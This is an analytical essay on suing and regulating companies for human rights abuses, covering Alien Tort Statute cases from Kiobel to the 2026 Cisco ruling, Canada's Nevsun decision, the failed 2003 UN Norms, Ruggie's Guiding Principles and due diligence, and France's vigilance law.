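Victims who cannot persuade a prosecutor to charge a company can sue it for damages instead. For about thirty years the main place to do this was the United States, because of the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over claims by foreigners for a tort, or civil wrong, "committed in violation of the law of nations" or of an American treaty. The law of nations is an old name for customary international law. Anyone suing a company under the statute had to show a violation of international law, so judges had to ask whether a company could commit one. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended almost all such suits without answering that question.

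### From diplomats to oil companies

Congress passed the statute after an assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia caused a quarrel with France. The national government had no court to hear such a case at the time. The statute was almost never used until 1980, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let a Paraguayan father sue a police official over the torture and death of his son.

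Early defendants were individuals. The first suit against a company was apparently a 1997 case against the oil producer Unocal, according to the Second Circuit's *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2010). Juries could award enormous sums, so many defendants settled before trial, and appeals courts had few chances to work out the law.

The statute grants jurisdiction, the power to hear a type of case, but doesn't mention a cause of action, the plaintiff's right to sue for a remedy. In *Sosa* (2004), a Mexican doctor sued a man who had helped American agents kidnap him. The Supreme Court held that the statute creates no causes of action, but that the Congress of 1789 had expected judges to allow suits for three wrongs listed by the English jurist William Blackstone: piracy, violating the rights of ambassadors and violating safe conducts (promises of safe passage). Judges could cautiously add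 others if the plaintiff identified an international rule about as definite and widely accepted as the rules against those three, and if the court decided that allowing the suit was prudent.

The doctor's claim failed at the first step because the rule he proposed against arbitrary detention was too broad. In a footnote, the Court told judges to consider whether international law extends liability to the kind of defendant being sued, "such as a corporation or individual". It did not decide whether liability extends to corporations.

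### The appeal courts disagree

In *Kiobel*, Nigerian residents accused Shell companies of helping Nigeria's government commit abuses against the Ogoni people. Two of the three Second Circuit judges held that no company could be liable. They reasoned that international law itself determines who is liable, that anyone relying on a customary rule must prove it exists, and that no international tribunal had held a company liable for violating human rights. They cited the decision at Rome to leave companies out of the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, and the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The tribunal was rejecting an argument that only states could be responsible, so its statement is weaker evidence against corporate liability than it looks.

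In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, the third judge, Pierre Leval (2010), objected that the majority's rule would let a business run a torture prison for a dictator and keep the profits, provided it incorporated first. He wrote that criminal courts exclude companies because many countries doubt that a company can have a guilty mind, which has no bearing on whether it should compensate its victims. International law forbids certain conduct and leaves each country to decide whether victims can claim damages. Customary international law doesn't require individuals to pay damages either, so the majority's reasoning would also have ruled out the suits against individual torturers that the majority accepted. Leval still voted to dismiss the case because the complaint did not show that the Shell companies had acted with the purpose of bringing about the abuses.

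Ten months later the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, sided with Leval in *Flomo v. Firestone Natural Rubber Co., LLC* (2011), a case about child labour on Firestone's rubber plantation in Liberia. The D.C. Circuit had just done the same in a suit against ExxonMobil (Bellinger, 2011, *Seventh Circuit Joins DC Circuit*). Judge Richard Posner wrote in *Flomo* that the factual premise of *Kiobel* was incorrect, because the Allies had dissolved German companies after the Second World War under customary international law. He added that someone always has to be the first defendant, as the Nazi leaders were at Nuremberg.

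Posner's historical example is doubtful, because the Allies' seizure of IG Farben was probably not a punishment for breaking international law. His distinction between a rule and its remedy is more persuasive, but he admitted that the two cannot be completely separated. He wrote that Spain would stretch international law too far if it prosecuted everyone who bought tires made with Firestone's rubber. He accepted corporate liability only for wrongs that a company's decision-makers had directed, encouraged or condoned.

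The 23 Liberian children who had sued Firestone lost anyway. The company did not employ them, as they were helping their parents meet quotas, and they had no evidence of how much work Liberian children did elsewhere.

Even a victory under Leval's and Posner's approach might not have established that international law binds companies directly. If international law forbids a manager to use slaves, and American law makes the company pay for what its manager did, a judge can award damages without deciding whether the international rule also binds the company.

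### The Supreme Court narrows the statute

The Supreme Court took up *Kiobel* to settle the disagreement, but decided the case on a different question after asking the lawyers to argue it. In 2013 it applied the presumption that American statutes do not cover conduct abroad. To overcome the presumption, a claim had to "touch and concern" the United States with sufficient force, and a company's mere presence there was not enough. All nine justices agreed that the Nigerians' suit failed, though four did so for different reasons. The Court left open whether companies could be liable at all, but the number of new suits fell steeply.

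*Jesner* (2018) concerned Arab Bank, a Jordanian company accused of passing money through its New York branch to groups that attacked civilians in Israel. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that plaintiffs could not sue foreign corporations under the Alien Tort Statute, but it did not bar suits against American companies. The majority cited the risk of diplomatic friction and the need to defer to Congress. Justice Anthony Kennedy also doubted that international law recognised corporate liability, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion.

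In *Nestlé* (2021), six men from Mali sued two American companies, Nestlé USA and Cargill. They said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, and that the companies had supported those farms with money and training. The Court ruled eight to one that general business decisions made in the United States were too weak a connection to the country. In separate opinions, five justices rejected a special exemption for American companies. Those statements didn't bind other courts, but they suggested that a suit against an American company over specific work done in the United States might succeed.

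### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The suit against Cisco Systems, a California maker of networking equipment, seemed to fit that description. China's Communist Party banned the Falun Gong spiritual movement in 1999. Falun Gong members and their relatives alleged that the Party wanted a national system, the "Golden Shield", to find believers online, and that Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) recounts the allegations, which no court had tested at trial.

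According to the plaintiffs, Cisco pursued the work knowing what it was for. Company files described Falun Gong as "viruses", and Cisco promised in its marketing in China to help with the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against the movement. Cisco engineers in the United States then built a system that analysed patterns of internet use to identify individual believers. The company later added video surveillance that, combined with facial recognition, helped the police find believers at protests. The plaintiffs said that officials used the system to identify and arrest people whom they then tortured, and used information about relatives to force believers to renounce their faith.

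The plaintiffs sued Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had aided and abetted seven violations of international law, including torture, forced labour and crimes against humanity. One of them, an American citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture under the authority of a foreign state. A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2023.

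On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both statutes. It held by six votes to three that judges may not create any new cause of action for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, and by eight to one that the 1991 Act does not cover aiding and abetting. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented on the first point but agreed with the result on the second.

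Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests on the separation of powers. She wrote that creating a right to sue is a task for Congress, and that the Constitution specifically gives Congress the power to define and punish offences against the law of nations. Since *Sosa*, the Court had ruled in other areas that "a single sound reason" to defer to Congress is enough to stop a judge from creating a remedy. Barrett found that there is always such a reason in suits over international law, because they may disturb foreign relations. Even a case against an American company usually requires a judge to decide whether a foreign government committed atrocities. Her second reason was that Congress had already chosen its own remedy in the 1991 Act. The Court in *Sosa* had expected a small class of new claims to be permissible, but Barrett concluded that none are.

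Barrett reasoned that to "subject" someone to torture under the 1991 Act means to cause it, whereas an accomplice may be several steps removed from the torturer. An official who orders torture can still be liable. The Act already did not cover companies, because the Court held in 2012 that "individual" means a human being.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. The statute mentions neither genocide nor Blackstone's three wrongs, so she saw no reason for judges to hear claims over those three wrongs but not over genocide. Barrett answered that lawyers in 1789 thought judges found such rights in existing law rather than making them. Sotomayor replied with evidence that the founders recognized claims beyond the three. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson and the attorney general, Edmund Randolph, thought foreigners could sue Americans who had abducted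 slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti.

She also disputed the foreign policy argument. Refusing a remedy can anger other countries too, which is why Congress passed the statute. Both Congress and the executive had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, and China had not objected to this suit, though it had objected to an earlier one against its officials. On the burden on business, she cited a study that found only 300 suits in the statute's history up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

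Sotomayor has the stronger argument about foreign policy, at least in this case, and her historical evidence is hard to reconcile with a limit of three. But the majority's main claim, that legislators should decide who can sue, does not depend on either point, and it would apply equally to a human defendant accused of genocide.

The ruling therefore does not settle whether companies owe duties under international law. Cisco did not dispute that the seven rules exist or that international law recognises aiding and abetting. Sotomayor wrote that, if the allegations were true, all agreed that Cisco had violated universally recognised rules. Her statement reflects how Cisco chose to argue its appeal, and the majority made no finding on the point. The ruling is still a large practical loss for plaintiffs. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* predicts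 that settlements, which had been the usual way for victims to obtain money, will also decrease.

### Nevsun in Canada

Six years earlier, Canadian judges had faced a similar question about who may create a right to sue and answered it differently. Eritrea conscripts its citizens into national service that can last many years. Three refugees said Eritrea had forced them to help build the Bisha gold and copper mine, in which the Vancouver company Nevsun Resources held a majority stake. They sued Nevsun for forced labour, slavery, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity. Nevsun asked the courts to throw out the claims before trial.

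The Supreme Court of Canada let the case proceed in February 2020. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that customary international law automatically forms part of Canadian common law, which judges may develop. She thought modern international law no longer concerned only states, and saw no reason in principle to exempt companies from rules that bind individuals. She also held that ordinary torts such as battery might not capture the gravity of slavery. The central holding, quoted in Mah's *A New Cause of Action* (2020), was that it is not "plain and obvious" that corporations "enjoy a blanket exclusion" from direct liability.

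Lawyers have sometimes overstated this ruling. Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada Case in Depth* (2020) says the majority held that a private party can be liable in Canada for breaches of international law abroad. But the majority decided only that the workers had an arguable case, since a claim at that stage survives unless it is bound to fail. It did not decide that international law binds companies.

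Four judges dissented at least in part. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe agreed that the "act of state" doctrine, under which courts decline to judge a foreign government's acts, did not apply in Canada. They objected to the claims based on custom because they thought that a rule forbidding conduct does not by itself let a victim sue for damages, and that Parliament should create any such right. Suzanne Côté and Michael Moldaver would have dismissed those claims entirely, partly because a Canadian court would have to rule on whether Eritrea had broken international law. These objections are similar to the two that prevailed in *Cisco*.

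The parties settled in October 2020 on confidential terms, so no trial tested the majority's view. Haynes (2021), in *The Shifting Pendulum*, called the decision revolutionary. The decision gave later plaintiffs a strong argument, but they would still have to prove that customary international law binds companies.

### Suing under national law

Plaintiffs can avoid the question by relying on national law. In *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues list several routes that *Cisco* left open in American courts, including state tort law, foreign law and a federal statute on trafficking and forced labour. The trafficking statute is narrow. In August 2026 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Deutsche Bank by relatives of three people killed by Islamic State, because the relatives had not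 adequately alleged that the bank took part in a trafficking venture (Law360, *Deutsche Bank Beats 2nd Circ. Case Over IS Banking Claims*).

Claimants can also sue companies in English courts under the ordinary law of negligence. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining group Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The villagers had to show an arguable case that Vedanta itself owed them a duty of care, and their claim did not depend on international law.

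In the largest recent verdict, a New York jury in October 2025 found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping Sudan's government commit abuses between 1997 and 2011 by handling its banking transactions. The jury awarded three Sudanese refugees $20.75 million. The bank had pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions on Sudan and other countries, and paid almost $9 billion.

The refugees sued under state tort law, but the judge applied Swiss law. Hon (2026) explains in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* that the bank's Geneva branch had carried out the transactions and that the court thought Switzerland had the greatest interest in the outcome. An American jury held a French bank liable under Swiss law for its part in atrocities in Sudan, but the verdict does not establish that the bank broke international law.

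In January 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to set aside the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026). He put thousands of similar claims on hold while the bank appealed. ECCHR, which supports the plaintiffs, says the wider group includes more than 20,000 refugees. If each received the average award of the first three plaintiffs, the total would be about $138 billion. This figure is only illustrative because the judge intends to try the other claims individually.

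BNP Paribas makes two main arguments about Swiss law. The first is that Sudan's government could not be held liable in Switzerland, so its alleged accomplice cannot be either. The second, set out in the bank's *Sudan Litigation* (2025), is that Swiss and European sanctions banned trade in arms but allowed ordinary transactions in goods such as cotton, oil and grain. The bank says that it financed only lawful trade, that this trade did not cause the plaintiffs' injuries, and that the judge wrongly kept its evidence of this from the jury.

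The Swiss and American governments both filed briefs supporting the bank in May 2026. Hausfeld (2025), a law firm representing the plaintiffs, says that the trial court repeatedly rejected the bank's reading of Swiss law as "unsupported". American judges must give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. Switzerland's support still makes the verdict look vulnerable.

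The appeal is pending before the Second Circuit, which decided *Kiobel* in 2010. If the court accepts the bank's first argument, companies sued under Swiss law for helping a foreign government could escape liability whenever Swiss courts could not hold that government liable. If it accepts only the argument about the excluded evidence, it could send the refugees' case back for a new trial before another jury.

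## The 2003 UN Norms and why governments rejected them

Civil suits rely on existing legal duties. The United Nations has twice tried to write a general list of duties for companies. Governments negotiated a code of conduct from the late 1970s and gave up in 1993. In 2003 a group of UN experts approved Norms addressed directly to companies, and a year later governments declared that the text had no legal standing.

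### The code of conduct

In 1972 President Salvador Allende of Chile complained to the UN General Assembly that the American company ITT had interfered in his country's politics. According to Sauvant (2014), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, that interference triggered the UN's work on a code of conduct. Many developing countries had only recently become independent and wanted a "New International Economic Order" that would give them more control over trade and investment. In 1974 the General Assembly called for the code as part of that programme.

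Countries that imported capital mainly wanted to restrain foreign companies. Countries that exported it wanted rules on how host governments treated investors, and hoped that a code with worldwide support would make their companies look legitimate and reduce criticism of them. The two sides could not agree on whether international law or only the host state's own law should decide matters such as compensation for nationalised property. Vocabulary was also disputed. Sauvant reports that socialist countries preferred "corporation" to "enterprise" because their own firms abroad were not incorporated and so, as they read it, would escape the code.

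The talks failed while governments were opening their economies to foreign investment, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016). Many developing countries now wanted to attract the companies they had once hoped to control, and capital-exporting countries were getting the protection they wanted from bilateral investment treaties, so neither side needed the code enough to compromise on it.

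### What the Norms required

The Norms came from experts rather than governments. The UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of 53 states that the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006, had a Sub-Commission of 26 experts who were nominated by states but served as individuals. In 1999 a working group of five asked one of its members, the American law professor David Weissbrodt, to draft a code for companies. On 13 August 2003 the Sub-Commission approved the final version, the United Nations' *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003).

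Most of the Norms' 23 paragraphs set out what companies "shall" or "shall not" do. Companies must not use forced labour, pay bribes, or take part in or benefit from war crimes, torture and other international crimes. They must respect collective bargaining and pay wages that give workers and their families an adequate standard of living. They must seek to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to abuse human rights, a clause that would have covered the accusations against Cisco. Other paragraphs deal with discrimination, consumer safety and the environment.

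These duties applied to every business. Weissbrodt and Kruger (2003) explained that limiting them to transnational corporations would have tempted corporate groups to disguise their structure. But the working group did not want to burden small businesses such as corner bakeries, so it directed implementation mainly at larger firms and those with links to transnational corporations.

The broadest duty in the Norms was the general one in the first paragraph. States kept the primary responsibility for human rights, but companies had an obligation to "promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and protect" them within "their respective spheres of activity and influence". Human rights lawyers normally use these verbs for states. Respecting a right means not violating it, protecting it means stopping others from violating it, and fulfilling it can mean providing something.

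The Norms require companies to respect and help realise human rights, including the right to drinking water, within their "sphere of influence", but they never define that phrase. Suppose a mining company is the largest employer in a district without clean water. It plainly must not poison the wells, and it probably has to supply water to workers living in its camp. But its influence might also extend to the families outside the gates, or to the whole district if its taxes pay for the local government. In a 2005 United Nations report, the High Commissioner for Human Rights called "sphere of influence" a non-legal concept that tends to cover people with some political, contractual, economic or geographic proximity to the company. That description could include everyone in the district.

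The Norms also provided for enforcement. Each company had to adopt internal rules, report on them and write the Norms into its contracts. Under the accompanying commentary, a company had to stop dealing with any supplier that refused to reform. UN bodies and other mechanisms, some of them "yet to be created", would monitor companies and take complaints into account. A company that broke the rules owed "prompt, effective and adequate reparation" to the people it had harmed. National courts or international tribunals were to apply the Norms.

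On paper, the Norms specified who was bound, what they had to do, who could find a breach and what would follow. But the Sub-Commission, as a committee of experts, could not give courts jurisdiction, so only states could put the reparation clause into effect. The Sub-Commission did set up one modest procedure itself, in which its working group would receive information about companies' conduct, invite each company to respond, and send out comments and recommendations.

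### A restatement that was also "nonvoluntary"

Weissbrodt and Kruger described the Norms as a restatement of the legal principles that apply to companies and as the first "nonvoluntary" initiative of its kind accepted at the international level. They argued that a text which gathers existing rules takes its authority from those rules, and did not claim that the Sub-Commission could make law. Like many UN declarations, the Norms would start as soft law and could become more binding as higher UN bodies adopted them and companies and governments used them.

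This reasoning works fairly well for forced labour and war crimes, where international law already binds private persons, but not for most of the other duties. The preamble says companies are "obligated to respect" standards in a long list of instruments. These include the World Health Organization's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which is only a recommendation, and the UN convention on migrant workers. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2004) shows the American delegate complaining, during a debate on indigenous peoples, that very few states had ratified that convention. Under the Norms, a company could apparently owe duties from a treaty that its own government had declined to join.

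Weissbrodt and Kruger acknowledged that there did not yet appear to be an international consensus on the place of businesses in the international legal order, and they wrote that the Norms incorporated best practices in corporate social responsibility. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Norms restated settled law.

### Supporters and opponents

Human rights groups welcomed the Norms. Amnesty International gave the Sub-Commission a list of 58 organisations that supported them, and Human Rights Watch called them the "most comprehensive and authoritative standard on corporate responsibility". The Geneva research centre CETIM and the American Association of Jurists wanted more. In a joint statement, *Draft Norms on Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations* (2004), they complained that the draft left several essential matters unresolved.

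Business was mostly hostile to the Norms, though a few large companies, including Barclays, Hewlett-Packard and Novo Nordisk, joined a project to test how firms could apply them. The International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. In a joint paper, IOE and ICC (2004) argued that only states owe duties under human rights law and that the Norms would "privatize" those duties. A government deciding how to realise the right to health must weigh hospitals against schools, for instance, and the two organisations thought companies should not make such choices. They also accused the Sub-Commission of giving the impression that it had changed international law by its own authority. To show that lawyers agreed that only states owe these duties, they quoted the executive director of Human Rights Watch, who had written that human rights standards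 formally apply only to governments.

The federations wanted the Commission on Human Rights to announce that states alone bear human rights duties and that the Norms had no legal significance unless the UN's law-making bodies adopted them. The Commission made only the second statement. On 20 April 2004 it decided that the Norms contained "useful elements and ideas" but that, as a draft proposal, they had no legal standing. It added that it had not requested the document and that the Sub-Commission should not monitor companies under it. An earlier version of the decision, the United Nations' *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and related business enterprises* (2004), had said, slightly more harshly, that the document had "not been mandated".

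The Commission adopted the decision without a vote. Cuba joined the consensus but objected that experts do not always need permission to carry out a study. The decision also asked the High Commissioner to report on existing standards for companies. Amnesty International's *Corporate responsibility breakthrough* (2004) celebrated the decision because governments on the Commission had confirmed for the first time that companies' responsibilities were a priority. Amnesty had reason to celebrate, since the Commission had rejected the status of one text without ruling out duties for companies.

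### Ruggie's critique

In 2005, the High Commissioner recommended that the Commission keep the Norms under consideration. Instead, the Commission asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a special representative on business and human rights, and he chose John Ruggie, a Harvard professor. Ruggie devoted a large part of his first report, the United Nations' *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2006), to the Norms. He found their list of relevant rights useful but thought that "doctrinal excesses" had engulfed the project.

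He argued that the Norms could not both restate existing law and bind companies directly, because existing law did not generally bind companies, except possibly for certain war crimes and crimes against humanity. Binding them more broadly would require new law. In his view, the drafters had simply asserted that many provisions of treaties written for states now applied to companies.

The two claims would be compatible if international law already placed these duties on companies, so Ruggie's argument depends on his reading of that law. That reading was sound in 2006, and no court has since found otherwise for the broad range of human rights. Ruggie saw a legitimate case for direct duties where a host government cannot or will not protect people, but he insisted that states would have to create them.

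Ruggie's other main complaint was that the Norms had no principle for dividing duties between states and companies. He described companies as "specialized organs" of society, with a narrower role than a government's. Without such a principle, the division depended on the phrase "spheres of influence", which he thought unfit for that purpose. The phrase came from geopolitics, and searches of case law had found no similar concept except in relationships close to that of a principal and an agent.

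Ruggie feared that in practice duties would fall on whoever had the capacity to perform them. In a mining district, for example, the local government might stop maintaining the wells because the company could afford to. The company would have a reason to look less capable than it was, and both sides could argue indefinitely over who should pay. Residents would also lose some control over public services, since they can vote out a mayor but not a mining company. Ruggie considered this weakening of governments' accountability to their own citizens far more serious than any unfairness to business.

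He concluded that the Norms were a distraction from his work, which effectively ended their prospects at the UN.

### What the defenders answered

Weissbrodt and Kruger had addressed some of these points in 2003. They wrote that no company, however influential, could be asked to replace a government, and they cited a clause under which nothing in the Norms reduced states' obligations. They favoured the flexible wording because it gave powerful companies greater responsibilities without imposing a single standard on every firm. That defence is reasonable for a guide to good practice but less convincing for a text that requires reparation, because a company cannot tell from it when it will have to pay. The clause on states' obligations doesn't help much either, since it preserves the government's duty to provide water without settling how much the mine must provide.

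Other defenders cared less about whether the Norms restated existing law. In July 2004, the International Commission of Jurists' *The Norms on transnational corporations and the role of the Sub-Commission* praised the experts for their "critical capacity to create new, and reinforce existing" human rights law. This argument was a good reason to let experts propose rules, but it conceded that some of the rules might be new.

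The defenders' best argument was practical. They told the High Commissioner that voluntary schemes work for well-intentioned companies but do not guarantee victims a remedy. Ruggie's own report contains evidence for this. He found that such schemes tend to leave out "determined laggards", who are the biggest problem. *Ominous Outlook for the UN Norms* (Manzella 2006), written on behalf of the campaign group EarthRights International, urged Ruggie to address the gap in binding accountability and predicted that his final report would leave it open. Ruggie had shown that the Norms did not legally fill this gap, but his own proposals in 2006 were mostly for further research, better tools for companies and more use of national law.

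*The 2006 Interim Report of the UN Special Representative on Human Rights*, a commentary on Ruggie's critique of the Norms, called his harsh language regrettable because readers might wrongly conclude that he had sided with business against any international legal responsibilities for companies.

### Law, drafting and politics

The legal objection was correct. To avoid it, the Sub-Commission would have had to present the duties as a proposal instead of claiming to restate existing law, and no rewording would have been enough without that change. But the federations overstated their case when they wrote that only a state can violate human rights. That fairly describes the main human rights treaties, but some of the Norms' duties rested on rules against war crimes and slavery that also bind private persons.

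The vagueness was mainly a drafting fault. The Norms left "spheres of influence" undefined, and one paragraph forbade companies to sell consumers any "potentially harmful" product, which would seem to include ordinary goods such as kitchen knives. The experts could have fixed much of this. The High Commissioner's report suggested that companies might have to respect all rights but take positive steps for only a narrower set. Several paragraphs, such as the ban on forced labour, needed little revision. The federations' concern about balancing competing interests went beyond drafting, but it applied mostly to the positive duties, most of which a narrower text would have removed.

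Governments never asked for a second draft, which suggests that politics mattered more than the law or the wording. Some objections were openly political, including the complaints that the Norms took a negative tone towards business and that nobody had shown a need for binding rules. Governments were also protecting their authority over the Sub-Commission. On the day they barred it from monitoring companies, they also told it not to give itself new functions, in a resolution sponsored by some 50 states. This fits Vázquez's theory that states resist direct duties for companies because they would lose control over enforcement.

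Experts and campaigners supported the Norms, but no large group of governments was prepared to fight for them. The old division between exporters and importers of capital does not explain the outcome. Developing countries had led the push for the code of conduct, but the United Nations' *Draft report of the Commission* (2004) lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Mexico and South Africa among the original sponsors of the decision on the Norms, alongside Britain, Japan and Australia.

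Some governments still wanted stronger rules. Kinley and Chambers (2006), in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, record that the resolution creating Ruggie's post passed by 49 votes to three in 2005, and that South Africa voted against it because it thought the resolution was too weak. Ruggie then wrote the non-binding Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. In 2014, South Africa and Ecuador led the resolution that began negotiations on a binding treaty.

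## The UN Guiding Principles and how a non-binding responsibility works

After rejecting the Norms in 2006, John Ruggie spent five years on an alternative that governments, companies and campaigners could all accept. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested his provisions on due diligence. Ruggie's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contains 31 principles with a commentary on each. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011, according to Shift, a non-profit that advises on their use. The endorsement was unanimous, and Ruggie and his co-authors later noted that the UN had never before endorsed standards that governments had not negotiated themselves.

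### The three pillars

Ruggie arranged the principles in three groups, which he called pillars. The first ten principles concern the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies. A state must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse within its territory or jurisdiction. Because this is a standard of conduct, a company's abuse puts the state in breach only if the state failed to take those steps. The duty comes from human rights treaties that states had already joined.

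Principles 11 to 24 set out the corporate responsibility to respect human rights. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm they are involved in. The responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size, even where the local government doesn't enforce its own laws. It covers all internationally recognised rights, which means at least those in the Universal Declaration, the two main UN covenants and the core labour principles of the International Labour Organization. Its scope depends on the harm a company might cause or be connected with, not on the company's "sphere of influence", the test used in the Norms.

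The last pillar is access to remedy. States must make sure that victims can reach a court or another body able to help them, and companies should have procedures for handling complaints.

### Why "responsibility" and not "duty"

In *Business and human rights* (2010), Ruggie explained that he called respecting rights a "responsibility" because international human rights law does not generally impose that obligation on companies directly. The final text states, "Nothing in these Guiding Principles should be read as creating new international law obligations". Accordingly, Principle 1 sets out what states "must" do, and Principle 11 what companies "should" do. Ruggie described the responsibility as a standard of conduct that society expects of business.

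The Guiding Principles are soft law, so they create no direct legal duty for companies. The Human Rights Council also set up no tribunal to hear complaints against companies that ignore them. National law may still require the same conduct. Principle 23 advises companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a question of legal compliance, partly because courts might convict them of complicity. The mental element of complicity is disputed, but the commentary favours the knowledge test.

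Because Ruggie's proposals had no legal force, they gained support that the Norms never had. The Financial Times reported in December 2009 that both business and pressure groups backed them. Ruggie also avoided his own legal objection to the Norms, because he did not claim that existing law already bound companies.

### Human rights due diligence, step by step

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm it does to human rights. Ruggie borrowed the term from business, where a buyer checks a deal for hidden risks to itself. His version must also cover risks to other people, even when those risks would never hurt the company.

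Suppose a European supermarket chain plans to buy frozen shrimp from a processing plant in Southeast Asia. Its first step is to assess the possible harm, ideally before signing a contract. The people at risk include the plant's workers, many of them migrants, and the crews of the boats that catch fish for shrimp feed. The chain should talk to them directly and in their own language, or consult independent experts if it can't. It might learn that the migrants paid large fees to recruiters and are working off the debt.

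A supermarket with thousands of suppliers cannot examine them all equally closely, so Ruggie advises starting with the areas of greatest risk. If a company can't deal with every problem at once, it should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right later.

Next, the chain has to act on what it found. It could require the plant to stop using recruiters who charge workers, and give a senior manager the authority and budget to enforce this. It also needs to look at its own buying department, because a policy against excessive overtime will probably fail if buyers earn bonuses for the lowest price and the fastest delivery.

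The chain then tracks whether these measures work. It could record how many workers still owe recruitment debts and check this with the workers themselves, because the plant's records may be wrong. Finally, it communicates the results in enough detail for outsiders to judge its response, but without exposing workers who complained. Companies whose operations carry severe risks should publish formal reports. Ruggie described the whole process as a move from "naming and shaming" by campaigners to "knowing and showing" by companies.

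Remedy is a separate step, for harm that has already happened. If the chain shares the blame for the recruitment debts, it should help repay them. The chain should also repeat the assessment from time to time and whenever it makes a major change, such as entering a new market.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. If the supermarket locks the fire exits at its own warehouse and workers die in a fire, it has caused the harm. It should unlock the exits and provide a remedy to the families.

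If the supermarket doubles its December order at short notice but keeps the same deadline, and the plant forces its staff to work through the night to meet it, the supermarket has contributed to the abuse. It should change the way it orders, take part in a remedy, and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change how the plant behaves, to reduce whatever harm remains.

The fishing boats are a harder case. If their owners use forced labour without the supermarket's knowledge or encouragement, the abuse is still directly linked to the shrimp it sells. The supermarket does not have to compensate the crews, but it should try to prevent or reduce the abuse, perhaps by joining other buyers to put pressure on the plant. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing the harm that leaving might do, such as putting the plant's staff out of work. If it has no reasonable alternative supplier,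 it may stay for a while, but it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the abuse, and it must accept the consequences for its reputation and finances.

A lot of money can depend on whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it, and the line between the two is not sharp. Ruggie counts omissions among a company's activities, so a supermarket that kept buying for years after learning of the forced labour might have contributed to it. Mares (2010), in *A Gap in the Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, had already asked what a group's core company owes when its affiliates infringe rights, given that the responsibility rests on a principle of doing no harm. The "directly linked" category partly answers this question, because a company in it is expected to act on harm it did not help cause, though not to pay for it.

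### How a non-binding text gains force

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are also non-binding, but each government that adheres to them must set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints against companies. It can offer mediation and publish its conclusions. Ruggie's 2009 report to the UN Human Rights Council mentions a case in which one of these offices found that a company had failed to exercise adequate due diligence, using the definition he had proposed a year earlier. In 2011, the OECD added a human rights chapter based on his work to its Guidelines. A contact point cannot award damages, so a company willing to accept bad publicity can ignore it.

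Contracts can go further by making voluntary standards binding. Ruggie's 2006 report for the United Nations describes one use of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a code on the use of police, soldiers and guards. A consortium led by BP signed a binding statement with the three host governments of the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan pipeline that all security operations would follow the code. Ruggie thought this could make the voluntary standards legally enforceable. The same method would work for the Guiding Principles, but usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the people living beside the pipeline may be unable to.

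Lenders can set conditions too. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, was about to require security risk assessments, based on the same code, for loans above $50 million. Ruggie expected some of these conditions to spread to the 39 commercial banks that then followed the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards for project loans.

Governments have similar power when they buy from companies or insure them. By 2010 the Dutch government was adding human rights criteria to its purchasing rules, and Sweden required state-owned companies to have a human rights policy. But Ruggie found that few export credit agencies, which insure and finance companies' foreign sales, explicitly considered human rights. Some said this would put their clients at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

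All of these methods depend on a company needing something, such as a loan, a permit or a public contract. They have much less influence over a company with plenty of its own money and mostly private customers. National legislation can also bind such a company.

### The French vigilance law

France was the first country to make due diligence a broad legal duty. Parliament adopted the duty of vigilance law on 21 February 2017. It covers companies that, together with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment, including harm by regular subcontractors and suppliers. The duty comes only from French law, which no treaty required France to pass.

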